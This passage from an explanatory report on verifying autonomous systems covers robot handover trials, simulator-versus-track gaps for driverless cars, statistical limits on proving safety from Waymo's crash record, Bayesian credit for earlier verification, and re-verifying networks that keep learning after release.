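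All of this depends on the new drive being exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. A drive in snow is not exchangeable with 99 drives in sunshine. The same controller must also drive the car every time, since a different one would take it into different states. Mitra and colleagues add that labelled data is easy to collect in a simulator but expensive to collect on the road. If the 99 drives come from a simulator, the 95% applies only to simulated drives.

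The number of drives also limits the probability the method can support. With 99 drives, that is at most 99%, using the largest error on the list. A claim of 99.99% needs at least 9,999 drives, with the true position known throughout each one.

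## What do laboratory trials and simulation find that proofs miss?

A valid proof can rest on a wrong model or a wrong requirement. Engineers can find such mistakes by checking the same requirement in several ways and investigating every disagreement between the results. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) calls this corroborative verification and validation.

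### A robot that hands over a table leg

Webster and colleagues studied BERT 2, a humanoid robot that helps a person assemble a table. The robot picks up a table leg, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person looks at the leg, takes hold of it and pulls gently. The robot should let go only if its sensors detect the person's gaze, hand and pull. The researchers wanted to know whether the handover success rate reached 95%, their target for a factory, or 60%, their target for a research prototype.

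They began with PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. They had not yet measured the sensors' accuracy, so they assumed that each sensor would give a correct reading 95% of the time. They also assumed that the person would make no mistakes. PRISM returned a success rate of 99.9995%.

When the robot's control code ran 100 times in a simulator, only 80 handovers succeeded. The simulated robot sometimes dropped the leg, a failure that the formal model left out.

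Neither figure was right. In 100 trials of picking up and carrying the leg, the real robot dropped it three times. Ten volunteers then practised until they had succeeded three times in a row, and tried ten handovers each. Of these 100 handovers, 88 succeeded. In the other 12, the robot dropped the leg twice, missed the person's pull seven times and missed their hand three times.

### Repairing the models

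The researchers first replaced the simulator's default weights, materials and joint limits with realistic values, made the simulated tracking system occasionally lose track of the leg, and let the simulated person pull more gently. After these changes, 439 of 500 simulated handovers (87.8%) succeeded.

The formal model was harder to repair. The researchers entered the sensor error rates from the trials, but PRISM still returned almost 100%. The model let the robot read its sensors repeatedly for up to 100 seconds, so a wrong reading only caused a short delay. But the trials had measured the 7.1% rate of missed pulls per handover, not per reading. The researchers changed the model so that each sensor reports once per handover. The chance that the robot detects both the pull and the hand is then 91/98 × 95/98, or about 90%.

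| Version of the formal model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Guessed error rates, repeated readings | 99.9995% |
| Measured error rates, repeated readings | 99.9995% |
| Measured error rates, one reading per handover | 90.0% |
| The same, with dropped legs | 88.2% |
| The same, with software crashes | 88.0% |

The crashes came from the simulator. In one of the 500 runs, the motion planner did not respond in time, and the control code could not handle this. Webster and colleagues could not tell whether the real robot would ever crash like this, so they included it as a precaution. If the robot does crash once in 500 handovers, a series of 100 trials would miss the problem about four times out of five.

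The agreement of the three methods to within 0.2 percentage points is weaker evidence than it seems, because both models took their error rates from the same trials they were then compared with. It also doesn't show how accurate the figures are. On their own, 88 successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 80% to 94%, at 95% confidence. That range is still enough to conclude that the robot meets the prototype target and misses the factory target, at least for trained users. Eight of the ten volunteers worked in robotics or studied it, so a harder test of the repaired models would be to predict the success rate for people without that background before running trials with them.

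### Situations that a method never tests

The handover study had other requirements too, and some methods never tested them.

| Requirement | Model checking | Simulation | Physical trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the person is not ready, the robot does not release the leg | Holds in every case | Held in 53 of 53 runs | No trial tested it |
| If the person is ready, the robot releases the leg | Holds with probability 88.0% | Held in 446 of 446 runs | Held in 88 of 98 trials |
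| The robot starts at restricted speed | Not modelled | Held in 437 of 500 runs | Held in 78 of 98 trials |
| Within 10 cm of a person, the robot's hand moves slower than 250 mm per second | Not modelled | No run tested it | Held in 90 of 90 trials |

The simulated person never came within 10 centimetres of the robot, although the volunteers did. The robot scored perfectly on releasing the leg in simulation because the check was badly written. It counted a person as ready only if the sensors detected it, so when the sensors missed a person's pull, the check passed the robot for holding on. The trials revealed this error because the researchers judged readiness from video.

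No physical trial tested the first requirement, because the volunteers followed their instructions and were always ready. The model checker's result does not fill this gap, because the researchers assumed in their model that people always behave correctly and that sensors never report a pull, a hand or a gaze that isn't there. They set the rate of these false reports to zero because they had seen none, but none could have occurred in trials where everyone was ready. They would need trials with distracted people to find out whether the robot would drop a table leg on someone who had looked away.

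Comparing methods takes a lot of work even for a task this short. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell and colleagues say that extending the approach beyond narrow collaborative tasks is an open problem.

### Requirements that the hardware could not meet

Trials can also show that a requirement is wrong. In *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022) studied a spacecraft meant to catch a spent rocket motor by its nozzle and pull it closer. They had almost finished the software when they wrote 20 requirements for it using FRET, a NASA tool that turns restricted English into temporal logic.

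They used the program verifier Dafny to prove five of the requirements, which concern the module that filters the camera's three-dimensional image and the module that chooses where to grip. The proofs cover a Dafny version of the original Python code, with simplified substitutes for the Python library functions. One requirement is that the filtered image is never empty. To prove it, the researchers made a filter in the Dafny version return its input unchanged whenever it would otherwise remove every point. The result applies to the spacecraft only if the Python code does the same.

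For eight requirements, they generated runtime monitors, which read the log files after each run. They tried the capture in a simulator and on a testbed with two robotic arms. One arm carried the gripper, and the other held a copy of the nozzle and could imitate the motion of a weightless object. Every requirement held in simulation, but two failed on the testbed:

| Original requirement | Why the testbed failed it | Revised requirement |
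|---|---|---|
| Pull the target 0.3 to 0.5 metres | The arm's safety mode enforced a shorter pull | 0.2 to 0.5 metres |
| Grip with a force of 180 newtons | This is the gripper's maximum, and it could not always reach it | 100 to 180 newtons |

Neither problem appeared in simulation because the simulated arm and gripper did not have these limits. Comparing the requirement with the gripper's specifications could have revealed the second problem earlier.

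The testbed met the revised requirements, but this is weak evidence of safety because the researchers based the new ranges on how real hardware had performed. Whether 100 newtons is enough in orbit depends on the target's mass and motion, so that question needs a separate argument.

To test the monitors, Farrell and colleagues reduced the force to 40 newtons. The nozzle slipped out of the gripper during the pull, and the monitors for both requirements reported violations. The test shows that the monitors detect a fault in a quantity they measure, but not that they would catch one nobody had anticipated.

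Some requirements were also easy to meet in the laboratory. For example, the target must be motionless before contact, and in the trials it was never set moving. A spacecraft in orbit would need a way to check this itself.

### From the simulator to the test track

Engineers rely on simulation far more than on trials for driverless cars, so it matters how often the two agree. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes how a simulator can create false confidence by missing failures that happen on the road, or raise false alarms about failures that don't.

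Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, measured both. Their car, which ran the open-source driving software Apollo, turned right at a junction while a pedestrian walked into the road, hesitated and walked on. They described the scenario in Scenic, a programming language for specifying ranges of situations. Three values could vary: when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The centres of the car and the pedestrian had to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, so a distance below 2.5 metres can mean a collision.

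A testing tool sampled and simulated 1,294 combinations of the three values. About 2% broke the requirement, and they followed no simple pattern that a few hand-picked tests would have revealed. The researchers then chose seven cases and replayed them at a Californian test site, using a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform. About eight people spent half a day preparing and another half day doing around 25 runs.

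| Result in simulation | Cases | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Simulated failures carried over in 62.5% of runs, including one collision with the dummy, and safe results carried over in 93.3%. The simulator was useful for deciding what to test, since the cases it marked unsafe failed about nine times as often as the others. The percentages are imprecise because there were so few runs. Even if all runs were independent, the true figures could be from about 24% to 91% for failures and 68% to 99.8% for safe results.

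The same test case could also turn out differently from run to run. In one case that was unsafe in simulation, the real car hit the dummy on the first run and stayed more than 6 metres away on the fourth. In another, the simulated car never came closer than 5.85 metres, but the real car came within 1.94 metres on one run and stayed more than 5.7 metres away on the other two. Comparing failure rates in simulation and on the track over repeated runs would be more informative than comparing single outcomes.

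The logs showed a likely cause for each of the six unsafe runs. In four, the planning software kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In one, the prediction software forecast that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in a collision, the perception software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second.

### Why the track and the simulator disagree

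Some of the disagreement came from the test equipment. The researchers had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, so its timing was never exactly as planned. To remove this effect, they used the actual timings from four track runs to simulate each run five more times. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not properly account for a slight slope.

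Fremont and colleagues measured the gap between simulated and real journeys with the Skorokhod metric, which gives the worst deviation between two journeys in space or time. If engineers can prove a limit on this deviation and the simulated car always keeps a larger safety margin, the safety result carries over to the real car. The clearly safe cases had margins of about 3 metres, but the simulated and real journeys differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds. They conclude that their simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

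Repeated runs of the same simulation differed by about 1 to 4 metres or seconds. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

More recent work has tried to separate the causes. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small model car around obstacles on indoor tracks. They compared four set-ups:

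- **Simulation:** the car's motion and its sensor data are both simulated.
- **Vehicle in the loop:** the real car moves across the floor, but the software receives simulated sensor data for the car's current position.
- **Mixed reality:** the real car moves, and the software receives real sensor data with virtual obstacles added.
- **Real driving:** the car, the sensor data and the obstacles are all real.

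Simulation and vehicle-in-the-loop testing differ only in how the car moves, while vehicle-in-the-loop testing and mixed reality differ only in what the car senses. In these comparisons, unrealistic sensor data changed the car's behaviour more than unrealistic motion did. Of the three methods, only mixed reality reproduced the real car's failures.

This suggests that engineers should give priority to realistic sensor data, but a model car on an indoor floor is not a demanding test of how well a simulation reproduces tyres and brakes. Simulating motion accurately could matter more for a full-size car on a wet road. In their 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that physical tests on scaled-down cars do not by themselves show how full-size vehicles will behave.

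The review covers 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap. Only 61 report more than one of four types of measure: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. A study that measures only how realistic its images are cannot show whether more realistic images make simulated failures more likely to recur on a track. The same problem affects the learned image generators that replace cameras in proofs.

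### Using a model checker to choose the tests

Simulation can also reveal errors in a formal model of traffic. In *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta use a model checker to create test scenarios. They give it a claim that should be false in the model, such as "two other cars never change lanes one after the other", and use the counterexample it finds as the scenario. The software then fills in details such as exact times and simulates the scenario with a learned driving system controlling the tested car.

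A monitor checks whether the car met its safety requirement and whether the intended scenario took place. If it did and the car broke the requirement, the engineers have found a relevant failure. If it did not, the formal model may be inaccurate, even if the car drove safely. Without the scenario check, engineers could count a safe run as evidence about a situation that never arose.

### What a proof may replace in aviation

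DO-178C is the main standard for airborne software. Its supplement on formal methods, DO-333, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. For example, they can use a proof to show that code meets its detailed design requirements.

Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Agent-driven Model-based Testing for Autonomous Systems*, quote the supplement as stating that tests on the target hardware are "always required". These tests are meant to show that the software meets its high-level requirements on the computer that will run it. They can also check assumptions made in the proof of the seL4 kernel, such as that the processor behaves as documented.

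Eder and colleagues propose a way to decide how many such tests are enough, using an autonomous freight train as an example. They start with small modules, for which a few tests can be as good as a proof. One module must brake the moving train while an obstacle is present and set the acceleration to zero once the train has stopped. Three short sequences of speeds are enough to expose any deviation. This guarantee holds if the code treats all positive speeds alike and the number of its internal states is within a limit that engineers find by analysing the code.

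Once the modules have passed, any remaining fault should lie in how the software and hardware work together. For the most critical systems, Eder and colleagues therefore want tests on the real train to cover every normal transition in the module models. Testers would also manipulate the position signals so that rare sensor errors occur often enough to test. Most whole-system tests would still run on simulated hardware in a simulated world. This saves time but requires a trustworthy simulation of the surroundings, and Fremont and colleagues lacked one even for a single junction with one pedestrian.

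### What practitioners report

Much of companies' work is proprietary, so it is hard to find out which of these methods they use. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of how practitioners verify autonomous components during development and monitor them in operation. The sample is small. Only 110 of the 129 respondents continued past the first question, and some of those may have qualified through experience with model-based software engineering instead of autonomous systems. They answered between April and June 2019, several years before guidelines for verifying autonomous systems appeared. The survey is therefore a poor guide to practice in 2026, and the researchers are repeating it.

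*In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports the views of people who test driving systems at several companies. They judge a simulator by its purpose, since one that is good enough for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception or hardware timing. Newer graphics methods make scenes more realistic but still do not reproduce reflections and materials well.

The participants also described adapting trained networks to run on the vehicle's computer. Engineers may store the weights with fewer digits, remove some weights, or train a smaller network to imitate the original. They then repeat the simulation tests, because the earlier results were for a different network.

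## How much can a record of safe operation show?

A fleet in service encounters situations beyond those that engineers chose for track tests and simulations. Its driving record also covers the whole car at once, so interpreting it doesn't require a model of the road or a set of contracts. However, it takes a great deal of driving to show that a rare event is rare enough.

### The zero-failure bound

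Suppose a car has the same small chance *r* of a fatal crash in every mile, and what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a fatal crash is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ʳⁿ. This falls to 5% when *rn* equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *r*, engineers therefore need about

*n* = 3/*r*

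miles without a fatal crash. "95% confidence" means that a car with a rate of *r* or worse would pass this test at most one time in 20. It does not mean that the car has a 95% probability of being safe.

People in the United States drive roughly 100 million miles per road death, so showing that an autonomous car is at least as safe takes about 300 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million. A single death during the test raises the requirement from 3/*r* to about 4.7/*r*. Small improvements take far longer to show. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a car truly 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive about 5 billion miles to demonstrate any advantage. Over that distance it would have about 43 deaths, compared with 54 for human drivers.

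Aviation sets a harder target for failures that could destroy an aircraft, at about one per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain this figure in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. A fleet of 100 aircraft flies about 10 million hours in its lifetime. If each aircraft has 100 possible failures of this kind, each must occur less than once in a billion hours to keep the expected total for the fleet to about one. By the zero-failure bound, showing that one of these failures is rare enough takes 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system running day and night, or 340 years for a thousand copies.

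*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the very low failure rates required of life-critical software, whether or not the software is fault-tolerant. This includes models that extrapolate from falling failure rates during debugging. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) pointed out that engineers may be able to build a system that meets such a requirement but not be able to demonstrate that it does.

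A record of safe operation can be enough to verify a modest target. If a farm vehicle must fail less than once in 1,000 miles, testing it takes only about 3,000 miles without a failure. For any target, though, the calculation is valid only if the system stays the same and future conditions match those of the test.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has the largest published record of this kind. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. According to Waymo's own analysis, they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas.

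To make the comparison, Waymo starts with the crash reports that US law requires it to file. It counts every crash that involved contact with a moving or temporarily stopped Waymo car and in which anyone reported an injury, whoever was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and mileage estimates from the counties where it operates. It then makes two main adjustments:

- **Unreported crashes.** The police never hear of an estimated 32% of injury crashes between human drivers, so Waymo raises the human rate to include them.
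- **Location.** Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of a city where its cars drive most. The resulting human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

The published differences and percentages imply roughly these totals:

| Outcome | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
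| Crash in which any vehicle's airbag opened | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Head-on crash in which an airbag opened | 9 | 13 | Too few to tell |

The first three differences are far too large to be chance. The remaining doubts concern the benchmark. Without the correction for unreported crashes, human drivers would have had about 700 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and the reduction would be about 74%. When Waymo announced the results in September 2026, it said that "at least" 841 people had avoided injury, but without the correction the difference is only about 510 crashes. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day, because its mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Its cars sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. This probably explains little of the result, since airbags open in empty cars too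 and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes overall. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did, although their rate was higher in Austin.

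The record is still too short to show how often the cars are involved in deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had had none, that mileage would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Waymo says it doesn't have enough miles for a statistical comparison of deaths alone, so it reports them only together with serious injuries.

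### Which version does the record describe?

Waymo's total combines every software and hardware version that has driven without a human driver. Combining them is a reasonable way to measure the service's effect on road safety so far, but the total is weaker evidence about the version on the road today. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that test miles support a reliability claim only for the software version that drove them.

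If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes and drove 10 million miles, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82.1% to 81.5%. Looking at the new version alone would reveal the change sooner, but with less data. If it caused serious injuries as often as human drivers do, it would have a 12% chance of driving those 10 million miles without causing one.

A long downward trend in failures does not show that the latest update is safe. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that reliability can improve on average while individual updates make it worse. A forecast based on the trend would not reflect a bad update until failures began.

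They also warn against using disengagements to measure safety. A disengagement occurs when a test car hands control to its safety driver or the driver takes over. Some drivers intervene when there is no danger, and some miss danger that happens to pass without a crash. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more and watch less closely, so disengagements can fall partly because drivers are missing more problems.

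Waymo uses a safety case, a structured argument supported by test results, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. It uses its crash record only after release, to check whether that process worked.

### What an average rate hides

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) describes the two incidents behind the decision. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and it also suspended driverless freeway rides in other states.

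The problem had occurred before. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. Its recall report described more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). The cars returned to freeways in July, after changes meant to fix the fault.

The California DMV said that Waymo's cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety", CBS News reports in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. This is compatible with an 82% reduction in injury crashes, because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to compare. Even if the comparison had included freeways, a car that entered a work zone and hit nobody would not have counted as an injury crash.

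An average crash rate can also hide a dangerous situation that the cars rarely meet. If one mile in a thousand passes through a work zone, and the crash rate there is 100 times the rate elsewhere, the work zones raise the overall rate by only about 10%. But the people working in those zones face the hundredfold risk.

Miles driven by a fleet are not independent, as the three cars entering the same closure show. All the cars run similar software, so if one mishandles a situation, the next may too. A million miles of varied driving can reveal more than a million miles on the same few roads, yet both count equally in the zero-failure bound.

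California will lift the restriction when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. To support that claim, engineers need to count encounters instead of miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car wrongly enters fewer than one closure in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 varied encounters without an error. They could stage many of these on a test track, as long as the staged closures resembled real ones.

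### Giving credit for earlier verification

The zero-failure bound is the same for a car with verified safety software as for one whose developers verified nothing. Bayesian inference can take the verification into account. Before the road test, an assessor assigns probabilities (the prior) to different failure rates, then updates them as the miles accumulate.

Few assessors could justify a probability for every possible failure rate. Zhao and colleagues therefore use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor makes only a few statements and the analysis uses the least favourable prior consistent with them. In their main example, the assessor is 90% confident before the road test that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. This confidence might come from verifying a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car when the learned software fails.

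The assessor wants to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. As long as there have been no deaths, the least favourable prior gives a 90% probability that the car is exactly 100 times safer than a human driver and a 10% probability that it is only just worse. A much worse car would be less of a problem for the assessor, because fatal crashes would soon show that it was unsafe.

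The odds in favour of the safer car start at 9 to 1 and need to reach 19 to 1. Every mile without a death raises them slightly, because such a mile is a little more likely with the safer car. If *p* is the human death rate per mile, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and *ε* is a hundredth of it, the assessor needs

*n* = ln(19/9)/(*p* − *ε*) ≈ 69 million miles.

That is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. The saving depends heavily on the starting confidence. Zhao and colleagues give the results for 10% and 90%, and the same formula gives the other two:

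| Confidence before the road test that the car is 100 times safer | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The last row follows because the assessor has already reached the required confidence. In that case the claim rests entirely on the earlier verification.

After a death, the formula requires about 1.6 billion miles with a starting confidence of 90%, compared with about 435 million for a test that uses no prior. The assessor said only that the car was *at least* 100 times safer, so the least favourable prior now allows for an almost perfect car. A death would be nearly impossible with such a car, so it counts as strong evidence that the car is less safe than the assessor expected.

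The method can also carry evidence over to a new software version. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles it needed without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. With 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and with 80% about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the old version's because the assessor has no direct confidence that the new version is 100 times safer than a human driver.

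An assessor also needs to know what kinds of failure occurred. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In their made-up log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervenes unnecessarily twice and misses two dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor could not tell how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that even an assessor who tries to use such coarse data cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

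Even a detailed log can be hard to interpret. When a monitor brakes the car and no collision follows, engineers have to reconstruct what the car would have done without the braking before they can judge whether it was necessary.

### A complex system with a simple backup

Littlewood and Rushby use proof in a different way. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

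Multiplying two systems' failure rates is usually the wrong way to calculate the chance that both fail, because the same demands (occasions when a system has to act) may be difficult for both. For example, a camera and a radar may both fail in heavy snow.

The calculation changes if the simple system might be perfect, in the sense that it will never have a critical failure caused by its design. Let *p*A be the chance that the complex system fails on a random demand, and *p*B the chance that the simple system is imperfect. The pair can fail only if the complex system fails *and* the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect backup, that it fails every time the complex system does. Imperfection is then a fixed fact about the backup and does not depend on which demand arrives. For known values of the two chances, the probability that the pair fails on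 a random demand is therefore at most

*p*A × *p*B.

If the complex system fails once in 10,000 demands and the backup has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷. Showing 10⁻⁴ for the complex system takes about 30,000 test demands without a failure, while showing 10⁻⁷ for the pair by testing alone would take about 30 million.

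Nobody knows the two chances exactly, and doubts about one system can affect confidence in the other. If the complex system fails because its designers misunderstood the requirements, the backup's designers may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a probability *C* that a shared fault makes both systems fail. They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value, in line with a limit that British nuclear regulators recommend for such claims. This raises the total to about 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the product alone, and a better proof of the backup would hardly reduce it.

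In a car, shared sensors are an obvious source of such faults. A backup that used the same lidar data as Cruise's software could also have detected only the woman's raised leg. A reactor can also be put into a safe state, whereas a car that stops on a freeway may cause a crash.

Unnecessary action can be dangerous in aircraft too. In May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903 was stalling and rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. As its specification required, a monitor treated the correct roll-rate readings as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays.

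### Where the prior comes from

Both methods need a number for how much trust a verified component deserves. According to Zhao and colleagues, assessors would base this number on the share of similar systems, with similar proofs, that turned out after long service to be free of safety faults. Tests and simulation could then raise or lower the number.

There is hardly any such history for verified systems. Littlewood and Rushby think that chances of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ are credible for well-verified software, but they admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. Under the same zero-failure bound, assessors would need about 3,000 comparable verified systems with no safety fault in any of them to support a figure of one in 1,000 from history alone. Fonseca and colleagues found bugs in all three of the verified prototypes they studied, although not all of the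 bugs would endanger anyone.

Critics therefore worry that such a prior is an opinion presented as a measurement. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes an industry standard that omits guidance on predicting reliability from development data, such as a program's structure or the rate at which testers found defects, on the grounds that the available methods did not give trustworthy results. Conservative Bayesian inference prevents assessors from adding hidden assumptions to their prior, but it cannot correct a starting confidence of 90% that should have been 50%. In the road-test example, that mistake would cut the requirement from 273 million miles to 69 million.

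The objection is strongest for components with few predecessors, such as a new perception network. It is weaker for a short braking program with a complete specification, because assessors can check the theorem and its proof themselves and focus their doubts on the sensors and the requirement.

Developers can also reduce how much depends on the prior by limiting what they claim. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues for releasing vehicles in stages. The first claim covers only a short period of operation by a small fleet, so a mistaken prior exposes fewer people to harm. Each period without a failure then supports a somewhat larger claim, provided the software and the roads have not changed too much.

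## What can be guaranteed if the system keeps learning after release?

A proof or a safe driving record describes the system as it was at the time. If developers freeze a network at release, its parameters (the stored weights and constants) never change, so proofs about it remain valid. Many developers instead retrain the network from time to time and can check each new version before releasing it. A third kind of system changes its own parameters while it operates, for example to compensate for a damaged wing. These parameters may change many times a second, so nobody can check each new set in advance.

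### Why yesterday's proof does not cover today's parameters

The two-neuron network *y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) provably meets its output limit of 1.5 for inputs between −1 and 1. If further training changes the weight in the first neuron from 1 to *w*, the output at *x* = 1 becomes *w*. The network meets the limit if *w* is 1.4 but breaks it if *w* is 1.6. The old proof covers only *w* = 1, so it doesn't establish whether the changed network meets the limit.

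Nobody can tell from a large network's weights what kind of change an update has made. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provably Safe Model Updates* that even well-meant updates can make a network lose abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Without a guarantee in advance, developers of safety-critical systems have to re-evaluate the whole network, which is often impractical.

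Even if the network is frozen, the rest of the system can change. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that a safety claim can lapse without any obvious failure, and lists recalibrated sensors, new firmware, different payloads and new users among the possible causes. A robot with a replacement gripper may drop things it used to hold, and restoring the old software won't help.

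### Re-verifying only what an update changed

When an update replaces one module, engineers only have to verify that the new version meets the old module's contract. If the module is a neural network, they can also reuse part of the earlier proof.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reuses work from an earlier branch-and-bound check when a network is updated. IVAN records the splits from the first check as a tree. The tree lists only which neurons the verifier split on, so it also fits an updated network with the same architecture. IVAN starts from the old tree and skips the large pieces that were too hard to settle last time. It recalculates all the bounds it uses, so it doesn't rely on anything proved about the old weights. On average, it verified updated image classifiers 2.4 times faster than a fresh check, and updated ACAS Xu networks 3.8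 times faster.

*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Olive, a tool that searches first where a counterexample seems most likely. Olive is faster than IVAN when the updated network violates the property and about as fast when the property holds.

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied how to reuse proofs across many similar checks of one network in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*. A verifier can store a template, which is a set of values at a middle layer for which it has already proved that the network gives the right answer. If the values in a later check fall inside the template, the verifier can stop at that layer. If a network has seven layers that take equal time to check, and the template sits after the second, each match saves five-sevenths of the work.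 If 60% of checks match, this saves 43% of the total work, minus the time spent creating and comparing templates.

A template has to be wide enough to match many checks but narrow enough for the proof to succeed, and for some networks no small set of templates meets both requirements. Das and colleagues built a tool that uses templates only when it predicts they will help. It was only 1.13 times faster on average than the earlier way of using templates.

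Engineers also have to update the safety argument around the network. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes marking, before release, the claims whose evidence may become outdated and estimating how much work it would take to renew each claim. After an update or a persistent runtime alert, engineers reopen the affected claims and decide whether each needs a proof, a simulation or a manual review. This saves work only if they have recorded what each claim depends on. Farrell and colleagues still list incremental verification of autonomous systems as future research.

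### Proving a whole range of parameters in advance

Even a check that takes minutes is too slow for a network that changes continually. Engineers can instead prove a property for a range of parameters before learning starts. The two-neuron network meets its limit for every *w* between 0 and 1.5, so training can move *w* anywhere in that range without a new proof.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute such regions for larger networks and try to make them as large as possible. Whenever training moves the parameters outside the region, their method moves them back in. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the new data or the training algorithm.

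*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applied this idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In one test, the program had to cross a frozen lake, represented by a four-by-four grid with holes in some squares. The researchers listed every square from which a move could lead into a hole. They computed a range for each parameter of the program's neural network so that, as long as all the parameters stayed within their ranges, the network would choose a safe move in every listed square. The calculation uses intervals, as in ordinary network verification, but the parameters vary instead of the inputs.

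They then retrained the program on a second lake with holes in other places. The table gives averages over ten training runs:

| Retraining method | Crossings of the old lake without a fall | Success on the new lake |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 10% | 100% |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

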